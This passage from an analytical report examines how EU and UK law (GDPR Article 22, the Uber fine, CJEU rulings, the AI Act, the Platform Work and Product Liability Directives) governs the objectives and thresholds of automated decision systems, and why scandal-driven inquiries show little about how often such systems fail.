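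In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 under this article and a related duty to inform people. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The authority found that the software also closed accounts permanently if ratings stayed low.

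The authority found no human review, so it did not have to decide how thorough a review must be. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from the French regulator, which cooperated on the case, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber disputes this for permanent closures, saying that people reviewed all of them and that it closed only 126 accounts in Europe for low ratings in 2021, according to Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations* (2026). Uber has appealed, and no court had made a final ruling by October 8, 2026. The finding about permanent closures may therefore be overturned. Uber's defence of the suspensions seems weaker, because it mainly argues that they were short.

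Courts and regulators have also addressed what counts as meaningful review. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court rejected Uber's claim that people had reviewed its decisions about drivers, because the reviews were only symbolic (Eurofound, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*). In its 2025 draft guidance, the Dutch authority argued that reviewers need real authority to overrule an algorithm and must use it when warranted (PPC Land, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026)). The draft also advises organisations to consider the nature of the decision separately from the quality of the review (*Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025)), which matters because even a careful reviewer can be applying a bad rule.

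Article 22 does not require an organisation to justify its threshold. Suppose a platform closes the account of any driver whose rating stays below 4.6. It could comply by assigning trained staff to check each case for malicious reviews or unusual circumstances first. This might save some drivers, but the platform would not have to explain why the threshold is 4.6 instead of 4.4. If 4.6 is too strict, many drivers who should have kept their income will still lose it, even if the review is honest and thorough.

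Two rulings by the EU's highest court extend the article's reach. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it. This applies even when a person makes the final decision, according to a document from the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. A company that builds a score can therefore no longer assume that only its customers are answerable for the result. In a 2025 case, the court held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles behind an automated decision. If a company wants to withhold information as a trade secret, a regulator or court must weigh the claim. A rejected applicant might learn the threshold from such an explanation, but not whether it was well chosen.

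The Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has gone further in its advice on risk selection by public bodies. *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken*, its letter about the tax administration, states that without a specific law, an agency may select people by risk only if it has examined and dealt with the risk of discrimination, and checks again periodically. This duty covers the selection rule itself, since an agency can't test for discrimination without looking at the rule's target, inputs and threshold together. If a similar duty had applied earlier, it might have exposed the use of nationality in the childcare model.

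### Other legal duties

| Law | When it applies | Does it reach the objective or threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Since May 2018 | Mostly not, though people can ask how a decision was made |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Since February 5, 2026 | Mostly not |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Deadline for national laws: December 2, 2026 | No, but a person must decide to suspend or close an account |
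| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | August 2, 2026 in the 2024 text; the European Commission proposed a delay in 2025 | Yes, through risk management and documentation |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Products put on the market after December 9, 2026 | Indirectly, if a bad choice makes a product unsafe |

The UK now generally permits significant automated decisions, as long as the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive information such as health data. Article 22A counts a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved, and Article 22D lets ministers define meaningful involvement. A British delivery company could therefore let software suspend couriers and offer a review afterwards. A courier who contests a suspension may get it reversed, but the rule that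 caused it still applies to everyone else.

The EU may move in the same direction. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. According to PPC Land, the Uber analysis would have been different under the proposed text. The Platform Work Directive would still require a human decision before a platform closes a worker's account.

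The AI Act comes closest to regulating the objective. It classes many systems used in welfare, employment and credit as high-risk. Article 9 requires their providers to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they defined beforehand. Under Article 11 and Annex IV, providers must document the main design choices, including "what the system is designed to optimise for". If this had applied to the American health score, its manufacturer would have had to record that the target was cost. Article 14 requires human oversight of the system in use, including awareness of automation bias, although the experiments with reviewers suggest that awareness alone won't be enough.

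The provider has to keep this documentation ready for regulators but does not have to publish it. An outsider could still be unable to check the objective, as with the undisclosed reward function of ACAS X. The Royal Commission went further for Australian government systems and recommended that agencies make business rules and algorithms available for independent experts to examine, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

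The Act also places most of these duties on the provider, while a hospital or welfare office often sets the threshold. Public bodies that deploy high-risk systems must assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use, which should lead them to think about false alarms. But they do not have to state how much worse they consider a miss than a false alarm. A short addition to the assessment could require them to do so.

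Robodebt would probably have fallen outside the AI Act. The Act's recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people, and its income averaging was such a rule. A simple rating cut-off may be outside the Act too. Article 22 of the GDPR covers any automated decision with serious effects, however simple the software.

The dates set in the 2024 text for high-risk systems may also change. The Commission's 2025 proposal would postpone the duties until December 2027 for most of these systems, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

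### Strict liability for defective software

The new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. If a defect injures someone, the manufacturer must pay compensation even if nobody was careless, much as Nissenbaum proposed. This partly fills Matthias's gap, because the injured person no longer has to show that anyone could have predicted what the machine did. But manufacturers can still escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

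A court could decide that a badly chosen target or threshold makes a product defective. Suppose the manufacturer of a sepsis alarm sets the default threshold so high that the alarm misses most cases, and a patient dies. The family could argue that the alarm lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and presume a defect if it refuses, so the family might learn at trial why the manufacturer chose that threshold. If the hospital had raised the threshold, the family would probably need a different legal claim, because the hospital did not make the product.

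The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost private data, but not purely financial losses or discrimination. A driver who loses a month's income, or a parent with a false debt, would have to rely on other laws. Many of the decisions discussed here do this kind of harm, so the directive matters more for medical alarms and vehicles than for welfare scores.

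### How often such failures happen

These cases don't show how common such failures are, because inquiries investigate systems that have already caused a scandal. Inquiries are also expensive. The Robodebt commission heard 115 witnesses and the government produced more than 958,000 documents, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). If a country held inquiries into five harmful algorithms, those five would be 10% of the total if its agencies used 50 algorithms, but 0.1% if they used 5,000. The reports would read the same in both cases. Other failures may have gone unnoticed.

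Inquiries and court cases reveal more about systems that take something away from people than about systems that fail to offer them something, because the second kind of harm is more likely to go unnoticed. People who received a false debt notice knew that something was wrong, and many complained. A patient who missed out on extra nursing because a score predicted costs would normally never find out.

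With hindsight, an inquiry can show that officials should have listened to the lawyers and researchers who warned about Robodebt, but it can't show how many similar warnings concern systems that later work well. A minister would need to know that before stopping every scheme that attracts a warning. Legal advice that a scheme is unlawful deserves an answer regardless of that number.

Auditors could estimate how often algorithms fail by drawing a random sample from a public list, such as the Dutch Algorithm Register, and examining each system's target, threshold and errors. Agencies would first have to list all their systems, including simple formulas like averaging that nobody thinks of as algorithms.
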